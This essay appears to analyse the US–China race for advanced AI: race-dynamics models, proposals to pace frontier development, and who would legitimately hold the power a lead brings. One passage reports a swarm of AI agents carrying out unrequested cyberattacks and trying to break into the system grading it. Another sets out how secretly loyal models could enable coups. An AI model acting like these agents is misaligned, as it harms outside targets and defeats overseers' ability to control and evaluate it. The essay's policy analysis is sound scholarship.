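China has strong reasons not to blockade Taiwan. A blockade could lead to war with the United States, and it would cut off the ordinary Taiwanese chips that Chinese manufacturers need. Beijing's interest in Taiwan is much older than AI, and AI alone would probably not decide whether China used force. The more realistic danger is that a crisis begins for other reasons and the contest over AI makes both sides less willing to back down. Delaney adds that if fighting over Taiwan had already started, attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish.

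TSMC, which runs Taiwan's leading chip factories, has begun making advanced AI chips in Arizona. As more production moves there, a blockade of Taiwan would do less damage to American AI. In the meantime, Chinese leaders who wanted to threaten a blockade would know that the threat was weakening, and Taiwan might worry that the United States had less reason to defend it.

### If the United States did become dominant

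Political scientists have argued since the end of the Cold War about whether a world with one dominant power is stable. William Wohlforth made the best-known case that it is, in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999). He argued that the United States was so far ahead in every kind of power that no other state could hope to win a contest for leadership, so none had reason to start one. US protection also reduced competition among weaker states. Wohlforth expected this to last partly because China, Russia, Japan and Germany are close to other strong states, which would resist if one of these four tried to match the United States.

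Christopher Layne had argued the opposite in *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993). States grow at different rates, fear any country with unmatched power even if it behaves kindly, and copy what made it strong. New great powers therefore rise, as they did after France dominated Europe around 1660 and Britain led the world around 1860. Layne expected several great powers by 2010. His date was too early, but China's rise since then fits his argument better than Wohlforth's.

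Nuno Monteiro argued in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that unipolarity can last without being peaceful. It prevents wars between great powers because there is only one. But a weak state that quarrels with the dominant power has no other great power to protect it, so it has a strong reason to get nuclear weapons. The dominant power may attack before the weak state gets them. The United States was at war for 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War.

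A dominant United States with superintelligence would face both problems. To avoid the decline that Layne predicts, it would have to stop other countries from copying its AI. If trade restrictions failed, its only option would be to sabotage or attack their projects, the kind of conflict Monteiro describes. AI might make such attacks cheaper and more reliable, but countries that feared them would have more reason to hide their projects or build nuclear weapons.

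Wohlforth's argument also begins after the United States had become dominant. The United States became dominant because the Soviet Union collapsed, and Soviet leaders could let their empire go partly because their nuclear weapons protected them from invasion. Amodei's "eternal 1991" would be harder to reach peacefully if American AI threatened to deprive China of the same protection.

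## Does a lead make advanced AI safer?

A lead over China gives US laboratories time to make their AI safe before a rival catches up, but the lead helps only if they slow down and use that time. They began to slow down in 2026, though by weeks at most. Dario Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for safety research. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts how AI will develop, thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. That is much longer than the US lead, so the group wants an agreement with China.

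### Where the extra time comes from

Advocates of a lead argue that it gives the leading country time for safety work. If the United States is 12 months ahead, its laboratories can stop for up to 12 months to fix a dangerous model without falling behind. Critics answer that a country has to race to get such a lead, and that racing leads to dangerous models sooner.

Both can be right, depending on how the leader gets ahead. Suppose US laboratories could build dangerous AI in 24 months and Chinese laboratories in 30. If the Americans hold back until China is about to catch up, nobody has dangerous AI for 30 months.

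| What changes | US could build it after | China could build it after | US lead | Time before anyone has it, if the US waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months | 30 months |
| The US speeds up | 18 months | 30 months | 12 months | 30 months |
| The US speeds up and China copies it | 18 months | 24 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| Export controls slow China | 24 months | 36 months | 12 months | 36 months |

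Speeding up American development doubles the US lead but adds no time for safety work, because China still reaches advanced AI after 30 months. If China copies the faster American work, everyone loses six months of that time. Only slowing China adds time, which is the best safety argument for export controls.

There is still a case for speeding up, because time to study AI's risks is more useful once models are nearly dangerous. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, since the models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying them would have taught researchers little about the risks of later models. A country that reaches nearly dangerous models early has longer to study them, but only if it then waits before going further.

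### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study how careful the leader of a race would be. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

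Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, *e*, which runs from 0 to 1. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose one of two such bitter rivals is 0.25 ahead in capability, and each knows how strong the other is. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.4, the second team could win by cutting its own to just under 0.15. That would give it almost a 15% chance of success, which it prefers to the nothing it gets if the leader wins. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.25. The second team could then win only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster, so it gives up and the leader wins with a 75% chance of disaster.

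If enmity were only 0.5, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.5. The second team could win with a safety level just under 0.25, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because it values a win by the leader at half of a 50% chance of a safe outcome, which is also 25%. In general, the leader's safety level is its margin divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

A bigger lead therefore makes the leader more careful, as advocates hope. A leader with a bitter rival can slow down by exactly the size of its lead, and one with a less hostile rival can slow down further, because that rival would rather see the leader succeed than take a large risk to beat it. Halving enmity increases the leader's safety as much as doubling its lead.

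The most surprising result concerns what the teams know. Take two teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities could each be anywhere from 0 to 2 with equal likelihood. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has little to gain from reducing safety. If it lowers its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises by five percentage points, but it adds a 10% risk of disaster to the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, so the two effects cancel out. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, so there is a risk of disaster whenever both teams are weak. When each team also knows the other's capability, even a strong leader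 takes risks if its rival is close behind.

The zero risk depends on the numbers chosen. If capabilities ranged only from 0 to 1, cutting corners would make more difference to who won, and the risk would be 50% even if nobody knew anything. With full information, halving enmity in the original example reduces the risk from 42% to 23%.

Jeffrey Ding has pointed out that fewer or less equal competitors do not always make the race in the model safer. When each team knows only its own capability, it bases its caution on that capability, so a wider gap does not make the leader more careful. Extra competitors can also reduce the risk. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range up to 6, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks. At lower capabilities, or when all teams can see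 each other's progress, more teams make a disaster more likely.

This makes the model on its own a poor argument for a large US lead. It also assumes that capability is fixed before the race begins, so we can use it to study how a leader might use a lead, but not to judge whether the effort to get one was worth the risk. The model also leaves out agreements. Publishing benchmark scores may make a race more dangerous, but inspections that let each side check the other's precautions could help them stop racing. Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

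### Amodei's case for slowing down

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the ability to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown. IFP, a US think tank, puts the number of signers at more than 1,300 in July, and Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, put it at nearly 1,400 by mid-September.

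Amodei went further in September. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, reports that as recently as January he had thought slowing AI was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

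The agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and that were unrelated to their task. Some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to break into the system that graded its performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. But Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He rejects the idea that this was one company's failure, because other companies, including Anthropic, had similar but less severe incidents.

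His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress. Some of this may be illegal without government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
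3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators come first because the other steps depend on them. A company will not slow down for long if it suspects its rivals are only pretending to.

Amodei believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to make models more reliable. He also says coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the US lead. That is true only if China slows too, or if something else holds it back.

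Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because China could pull ahead if they slowed by more. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) discusses this passage at length. The race model gives a similar result for bitter rivals. Export controls are meant to hold China back, and each month they add to the lead is another month that American laboratories can spend on safety.

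Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, yet when discussing China he treats the same systems as obedient weapons of the state that owns them. Tegmark made a similar complaint about the entente.

### A speed limit for AI that builds AI

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, let outsiders test them and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and let the government set the pace of frontier AI development more generally. Amodei kept the third step of his September plan, including the export controls.

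The speed limit is the newest part. A company that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei's description of the limit as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". The wait would give people time to examine each model before it helped to build one they understood even less.

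Research continues during the wait because the laboratory can keep using its previous model. Suppose that model lets it work at twice the human pace, and the new one would raise this to two and a half times. During a 60-day wait, the laboratory does 120 days' worth of human research instead of 150. The new model then takes 12 days to do the missing 30 days' worth, so the wait delays the laboratory by only 12 days. If the new model would have raised the pace to four times the human pace, the delay would be 30 days. The rule therefore slows a laboratory most when its models are improving in large jumps, which is when the loop is most dangerous.

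Amodei had considered pacing AI more generally, either by limiting the compute that companies use to make models more capable or by blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, he now prefers the second approach because it rewards companies for making models safer. This approach also requires someone to judge how safe a model is, which is hard because nobody has a reliable test.

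Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei still calls pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he thinks people can build it safely. But Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that in December he said he would support a pause if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

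### Why the AI Futures Project wants more

The AI Futures Project responded to the second essay the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the evaluators, the testing and the waiting period, but thinks they are far from enough. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and says little about other countries. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI helped with the safety research. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would probably need an international agreement.

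The group's forecasting model suggests that the waiting period would achieve little by itself. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Keeping to it throughout would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. Anthropic also postponed its next pretraining run by six weeks, but Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

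These figures generously assume that the 60-to-90-day wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, whereas Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities. The figures are also medians of wide ranges, and they depend on how much each new model speeds up research, which METR could estimate only roughly even with Anthropic's internal data.

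Gould and Bostock ran the group's latest model for a later milestone. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the year or two he hopes for. Because they used the same model, their result does not independently confirm Lifland's.

A limit on compute would do more. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies use no more than 15% of their compute to make AI more capable. They estimate that such a cap, if it began in January 2027, would delay by a year the intelligence explosion, the rapid acceleration that could follow when AI improves itself. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for this research and 19% to serve customers. Under a cap it could sell much of the compute this freed, which would make slowing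 down less painful. Larsen and Dean still think a year would probably be too little, and want governments to use that time to set up something more lasting.

### Pausing before the talks

The AI Futures Project would rather have American companies stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. Washington would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing, and would try to slow China down too.

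Amodei and Lifland therefore agree on more than they seem to. Both would accept an international halt, and both would hold China back if it refused. They disagree about who should move first. Amodei wants a verifiable agreement before anyone stops, while Lifland hopes an American pause will help produce one. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on the same question in 1946.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers a pause a mistake if it only means resuming later from a worse position. A lead of six to nine months makes that a serious danger. If American research stopped and China's did not slow, China would catch up within a year. In 2026 the two governments took four months to go from agreeing to hold talks on AI to agreeing on a channel for reporting incidents. A treaty that limited research and sent inspectors into laboratories would surely take longer.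 Washington could end the pause before China caught up, but Chinese negotiators would know that and could simply wait.

A successful treaty would also have drawbacks. The United States would give up its technological lead, everyone would go without some useful AI, and inspections could leak secrets. People who expect racing to end in catastrophe think a treaty is worth these drawbacks. Those who think, like Amodei, that careful companies can make the risks very small have much less reason to accept a treaty.

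### The lead as a time budget

The table compares the length of the lead with the delay each proposal would cause. It assumes that China keeps going at its own pace, so the United States loses a month of its lead for each month of delay. The last row uses five years as an example of "many years".

| Proposal or goal | Delay | 3-month lead | 12-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 2.5 months left | 11.5 months left | 23.5 months left |
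| 60-to-90-day wait | 2 months | 1 month left | 10 months left | 22 months left |
| 15% cap on research compute | 12 months | 9 months short | Nothing left | 12 months left |
| Amodei's "year or two", at its longest | 24 months | 21 months short | 12 months short | Nothing left |
| Five years of safety work | 60 months | 57 months short | 48 months short | 36 months short |

Almost any US lead would cover the 60-to-90-day wait, though a three-month lead would not if the automation of white-collar work were what mattered. With the present lead of six to nine months, the compute cap would leave the United States three to six months behind China. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants by 2028 would cover the year or two that Amodei hopes for, if the United States used nearly all of it. No one expects a lead long enough to cover five years.

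A cautious government could not use its whole lead anyway, because it doesn't know exactly how long the lead is. If Washington believed it was eight months ahead but might be only four, it would probably use just four months.

The US lead may allow more delay than the table suggests. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing down at home would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from. The copying model from the discussion of dominance gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the speed of catching up is 0.5, the US lead settles at about seven months. Suppose American progress then falls to half its speed. If China kept up its old pace, it would catch up after 14 months, and the United States would have gained seven months of delay, equal to its lead. But part of China's old pace came from copying, and there is less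 to copy as the gap narrows. Allowing for that, China needs 22 months to catch up, and the United States gains 11 months of delay. The extra four months are useful, but the total is still less than a year.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that measuring the US lead over China in months understates the American advantage. Parrack sees the real advantage as AI compute, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. That advantage remains when American researchers slow down, and it matters more as AI takes over more of their work. On this view, the United States could let the gap in models shrink and still be the stronger country.

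Parrack also considers how this could go wrong. China might pool its compute while American companies could not. If five companies shared the American total equally, each would have less than twice as much as a single Chinese project. Export controls might also fail during the slowdown. And if the United States has let China come close, China might have an idea that the United States cannot quickly match with extra chips.

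### Did anyone spend the lead in 2026?

Anthropic's wait and its postponed training run show that a leading company will give up a little speed. Parekh reports that OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused the training of its most capable models in September. But Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one it wants Congress to require, and by Lifland's estimates neither the wait nor the postponement uses up more than a few weeks of the lead.

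One reason is that no single company holds the lead over China. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with each other, and a company that stopped for six months would probably lose customers to an American rival before a Chinese one caught up. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call for a slowdown on the day he published it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had come out against the idea two days earlier. A company that backs a collective slowdown does not have to give up anything until the others agree to one.

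They have not yet agreed on what to do. Leicht complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, but did not suggest a waiting period or a role for government in enforcing them. Amodei wants an agency that can stop a training run. Most of these plans also depend on knowing what companies do with their chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that a company could obey a waiting period on the computers that inspectors watch and break it on others. The paper therefore proposes that auditors verify regular reports of how each company uses its compute.

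The US government has done less to slow AI than the companies have. Leicht and Singer wrote in September that President Trump had shown no interest in pacing and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. Later that month, the White House advocated steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill, but Trump would have to sign it. The government's most forceful intervention of the year, the June ban on foreign access to two Anthropic models, restricted who could use those models, not how fast companies could build new ones.

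Chinese developers are under similar pressure. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a September blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his skills within a year. Liu reasons that if he held up DeepSeek's training, other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he writes. He also says he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI to everyone, so an American lead gives him another reason to keep going.

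### Do export controls get in the way?

Amodei proposes seeking China's cooperation while trying to keep China behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts this combination and agrees that the United States has ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. In his November essay, Amodei supports three bills to tighten the controls. Even if China never cooperates, the controls still give the United States more time, which is a strong reason to keep them.

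The controls also make cooperation less likely. Chinese officials and researchers have dismissed the plan as containment, and some Americans also criticize it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the problem to the early 2020s, when a general concern about the misuse of AI turned into a focus on China. Washington then supported American companies pursuing AGI while trying to slow their Chinese competitors. Someone in Beijing who has watched this policy since 2022 could easily see a proposal to slow down together as another part of it. In the race model, the controls make the leader more careful by widening its lead, but they may also make it less careful by raising enmity. If they doubled both the lead and the enmity, the leader would be no safer than before.

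Export controls also affect how well an agreement to limit AI research could be verified. A system for tracking chips could help inspectors count China's compute. But the controls give Chinese companies a reason to hide smuggled chips and to rent others through intermediaries, and the agreement would have to cover those chips as well. China would be more willing to declare them if it would not lose them as a result.

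The two governments can still prepare for an agreement. IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to draft joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. Leicht and Singer think such preparation is necessary because nobody yet knows which verification methods will work.

They also think China may drop its opposition once Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. A longer American lead would postpone that moment. Amodei changed his mind about slowing down only after American agents had attacked real targets, and the further behind Chinese laboratories are, the later they are likely to have a similar experience.

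## Who would hold the power, and by what right?

If the United States kept a large lead in AI, a small number of American officials and company executives would hold most of the power it brought, and only American voters and institutions could remove or restrain them. China's leaders face much weaker checks. But the roughly 96% of the world's people who live outside the United States would have no vote.

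Whether such power would be legitimate depends on consent, accountability and reversibility. Consent means the people affected, or governments that represent them, have agreed to the arrangement. Accountability means someone can remove or punish those in charge if they abuse their position. Reversibility means people can change the arrangement if it turns out badly. A president who wins a fair election and then cancels the next one starts with consent, but escapes accountability and makes the result hard to reverse.

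### The case for a democratic lead

*The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published in January 2026, sets out the moral case for a democratic lead. He asks readers to think of millions of copies of a powerful AI model in a data centre as a new country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He worries, among other things, that whoever controlled this country could use it to seize power.

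Dictators today depend on people to read letters, make arrests and fire on crowds, and some of those people refuse. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 staff and roughly 180,000 informers to watch 16 million people, or one for every 60 citizens. An AI system that read every message would need hardly any of these staff and informers. Amodei fears that governments with such surveillance and armed drones could repress people so cheaply and completely that nobody could overthrow them. Weber (2025), in *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous*, argues that AI is already making Chinese repression smarter and cheaper, and that the Communist Party wants to export it.

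A democratic government can also abuse AI, but voters can replace it, judges can overrule it and journalists can expose it. If one country is going to be ahead, advocates of a US lead want it to be one whose leaders can lose an election. These checks matter most if AI could make a dictatorship permanent, since a bad elected government usually lasts only a few years.

Amodei counts democracies among the possible abusers of AI. He lists those that are competitive in AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party and before other autocracies and AI companies. He says democracies should use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home entirely illegitimate, and would support new laws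 or even a constitutional amendment to prevent them. He finds autonomous weapons harder to judge because democracies may need them. His main concern about these weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", since a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

These limits protect a democracy's own citizens. Abroad, Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Many people in those countries might welcome that, but they would have no say in it. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei that the United States should not sell chips to China, but thinks the United States is the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others.

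### How the three end-states compare

| End-state | Who consents | Who can hold the powerful to account | How people could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain with China | The two governments | Each government, if it can check on the other and respond | Either side could leave |
| Coalition of democracies | Member governments | Each member's voters, for their own government only | Members could leave but might lose American AI |
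| Lasting dominance | American voters, at most | American voters, courts and Congress | The United States would have to give up its position |

A bargain would give China a say, but how much of one would depend on how Washington got it to agree. If China signed because the United States had threatened to cut off its trade, its consent would be like that of someone who signs a contract under pressure. International law treats a treaty as void if one side obtained it by threatening force, but does not clearly extend that rule to economic threats. A bargain would also leave out every other country, although an accident with advanced AI could harm all of them.

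In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes a coalition of fully sovereign states. Countries could join if they met its standards, which would include rejecting AI-powered repression. Joining would amount to real consent if a country could refuse without serious harm. But Amodei also wants to make staying outside less and less attractive, and the better this works, the less joining shows that a country agrees with the coalition's aims.

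Dominance does worst, especially on reversibility. Its supporters could answer that some changes should be permanent, such as the abolition of slavery. But abolition ended one particular wrong, whereas lasting dominance would protect whatever future US governments decided to do.

### Could a national lead become a lead for a few people?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. Anyone who tries this today needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate. AI could do their jobs, which would remove a check on rulers that constitutions have not had to spell out.

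South Korea relied on that check in December 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law, and Yoon gave in within hours. When the Constitutional Court later removed him from office, it credited the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Armed robots would have carried out the same orders in full unless someone had designed them to hold back.

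A plot that needs ten people is much easier to carry out than one that needs a thousand. Suppose a plot fails if any participant refuses or exposes it, and each independently has a 1% chance of doing so. The chance that everyone goes along is about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000 participants and about 90% with ten. The actual odds would differ, because real plots can survive a few refusals and people influence one another.

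Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier, and propose safeguards against each.

| How AI could help a small group | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| Leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal only to them | Require government AI to obey the law; buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers |
| Someone at an AI company trains a model to be secretly loyal to them | Audit models for hidden loyalties; tighten security inside the company |
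| A few insiders keep the best models to themselves and use them to plan, hack, persuade or design weapons | Share the models with several independent groups; increase oversight of AI companies |

Exclusive access to the best models becomes more dangerous as the lead grows. Anyone who misused the best American model today would face opponents whose models were only months behind, including people who had downloaded a Chinese one. If China and the open models were two years behind, the main check would be competition among American companies. A single national project that pooled the country's best chips and researchers might be the quickest way to extend the lead, but it would remove that check too.

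Some of the safeguards also make a lead harder to keep. Every court, legislator or auditor with access to a frontier model is another target for spies. A government that wants to stop China from copying American work therefore has a good reason for secrecy, but officials can use the same reason to hide abuses.

Mowshowitz thinks AI could undermine democracy without a coup. Governments have had to pay attention to ordinary people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and he expects AI to end that dependence. Amodei, who shares some of this worry, writes that the social contract behind democracy may stop working if the economy no longer needs most of the population. Such a country could still hold elections, but a government that ignored the results would have less to fear from a general strike.

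In his June essay, Amodei proposes several legal protections. Courts or a legal review panel might be able to switch off autonomous weapons, and the government could not use such weapons against Americans. Agencies could no longer get around privacy law by buying people's data in bulk from companies. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have the right to AI at least as capable as the government's. He also worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He points to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one kind of check on a company.

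In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting AI companies shape their own oversight. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. Karpf expects evaluators without that backing to be outmatched by the companies or hired away by them at higher pay. Amodei's November proposals would require the evaluators by law, which partly answers this objection.

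### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over which of them could limit the military's use of AI. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work, but its contracts still barred the military from using Claude to spy on Americans en masse or run lethal autonomous weapons. In January Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him three days to agree.

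Anthropic refused, and on March 3 Hegseth declared that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk, a label for products that someone might tamper with. The Pentagon soon ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives this timeline from the court's opinion. As part of the Pentagon's case, Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed out that Anthropic could alter Claude's safeguards and parameters. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

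The two courts that heard the dispute reached different results because Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. On August 27 a federal court in California set aside the designation under the narrower law, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one.

The majority in Washington held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, because the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said it has no remote "kill switch", but the judges answered that it still shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge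 Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deliberate subversion, and warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

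The Pentagon has a reasonable argument about accountability, since Hegseth answers to an elected president and nobody elected Anthropic. An army should also worry about a supplier that can change how its AI behaves, and *AI-Enabled Coups* warns of this kind of hidden control. Anthropic is not a neutral guardian of civil liberties either. According to The Decoder, the company had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and supplies Claude through Palantir, whose software helps immigration officers track down migrants.

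But "any lawful use" is a weak limit when the law is out of date. Agencies can already buy data about Americans in bulk, and AI makes that data far more revealing. If AI takes over the jobs of soldiers who could refuse orders, a company's refusal to supply it may be one of the few refusals left. Congress could settle the matter by deciding what the military may do with AI, whoever supplies it, but it has not, and neither court ruled on whether mass surveillance or autonomous weapons are acceptable. The United States has so far left these limits to contract negotiations and procurement law.

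### People with no vote in either country

The United States and China together have about a fifth of the world's people. A coalition of the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Canada and Australia would represent about 13%. Adding India would raise that to about 31%.

Most countries have also had little part in making international rules for AI. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none.

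International polling suggests that more people trust the United States than China to regulate AI, but that fewer than half trust the United States. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries whether they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. The median share who trusted the EU was 53%, against 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Among Americans, 44% trusted their own country and 47% did not. The question was about regulation, not about which power people would like to see ahead, and Pew asked it more than a year before Washington cut off foreign access to Fable and Mythos.

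*Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (ChinaFile, 2026) reports that foreigners are adopting Chinese models even though those models censor their answers. A company that wants cheap translation may not care what a model will say about Tiananmen Square. This suggests that democratic values alone will not win customers for American AI, though a company that uses a Chinese model does not necessarily want China to lead.

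Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* argues that Amodei is wrong to judge governments by whether they are authoritarian, because that describes how they treat their own people. Foreigners need to know whether a government will attack them, and the article considers the American record on this far worse than China's, citing Vietnam, the wars after 2001 and the capture of Venezuela's president. It doesn't mention China's military pressure on Taiwan or in the South China Sea, and a country that has fought few recent wars might act differently if it became much stronger than everyone else. But the basic point is sound, because elections let Americans punish a government that harms them but give no such power to the people it harms abroad.

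### What Chinese researchers fear

Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who said he had no choice but to join the arms race, expects AI to lead to one of two extremes. In one, which he calls communism, everyone's living standards rise. The other resembles the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few technology companies control most resources and everyone else has only weak AI. He thinks Anthropic would bring about the second if it controlled the best AI forever, and compares this to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

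Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent but found that most comments on Chinese technology forums supported Liu. Some described Anthropic as "techno-fascist". The people on these forums have the closest contact with American AI researchers of anyone in China, and Zhang thinks they are starting to conclude that the Americans are motivated only by hostility to China. When Zhang explained Amodei's reasoning to a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years, the man found it almost too simple to believe. Analysts in Beijing usually look for a commercial motive or a coordinated plot instead. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) offers one such explanation for Anthropic's May policy paper.

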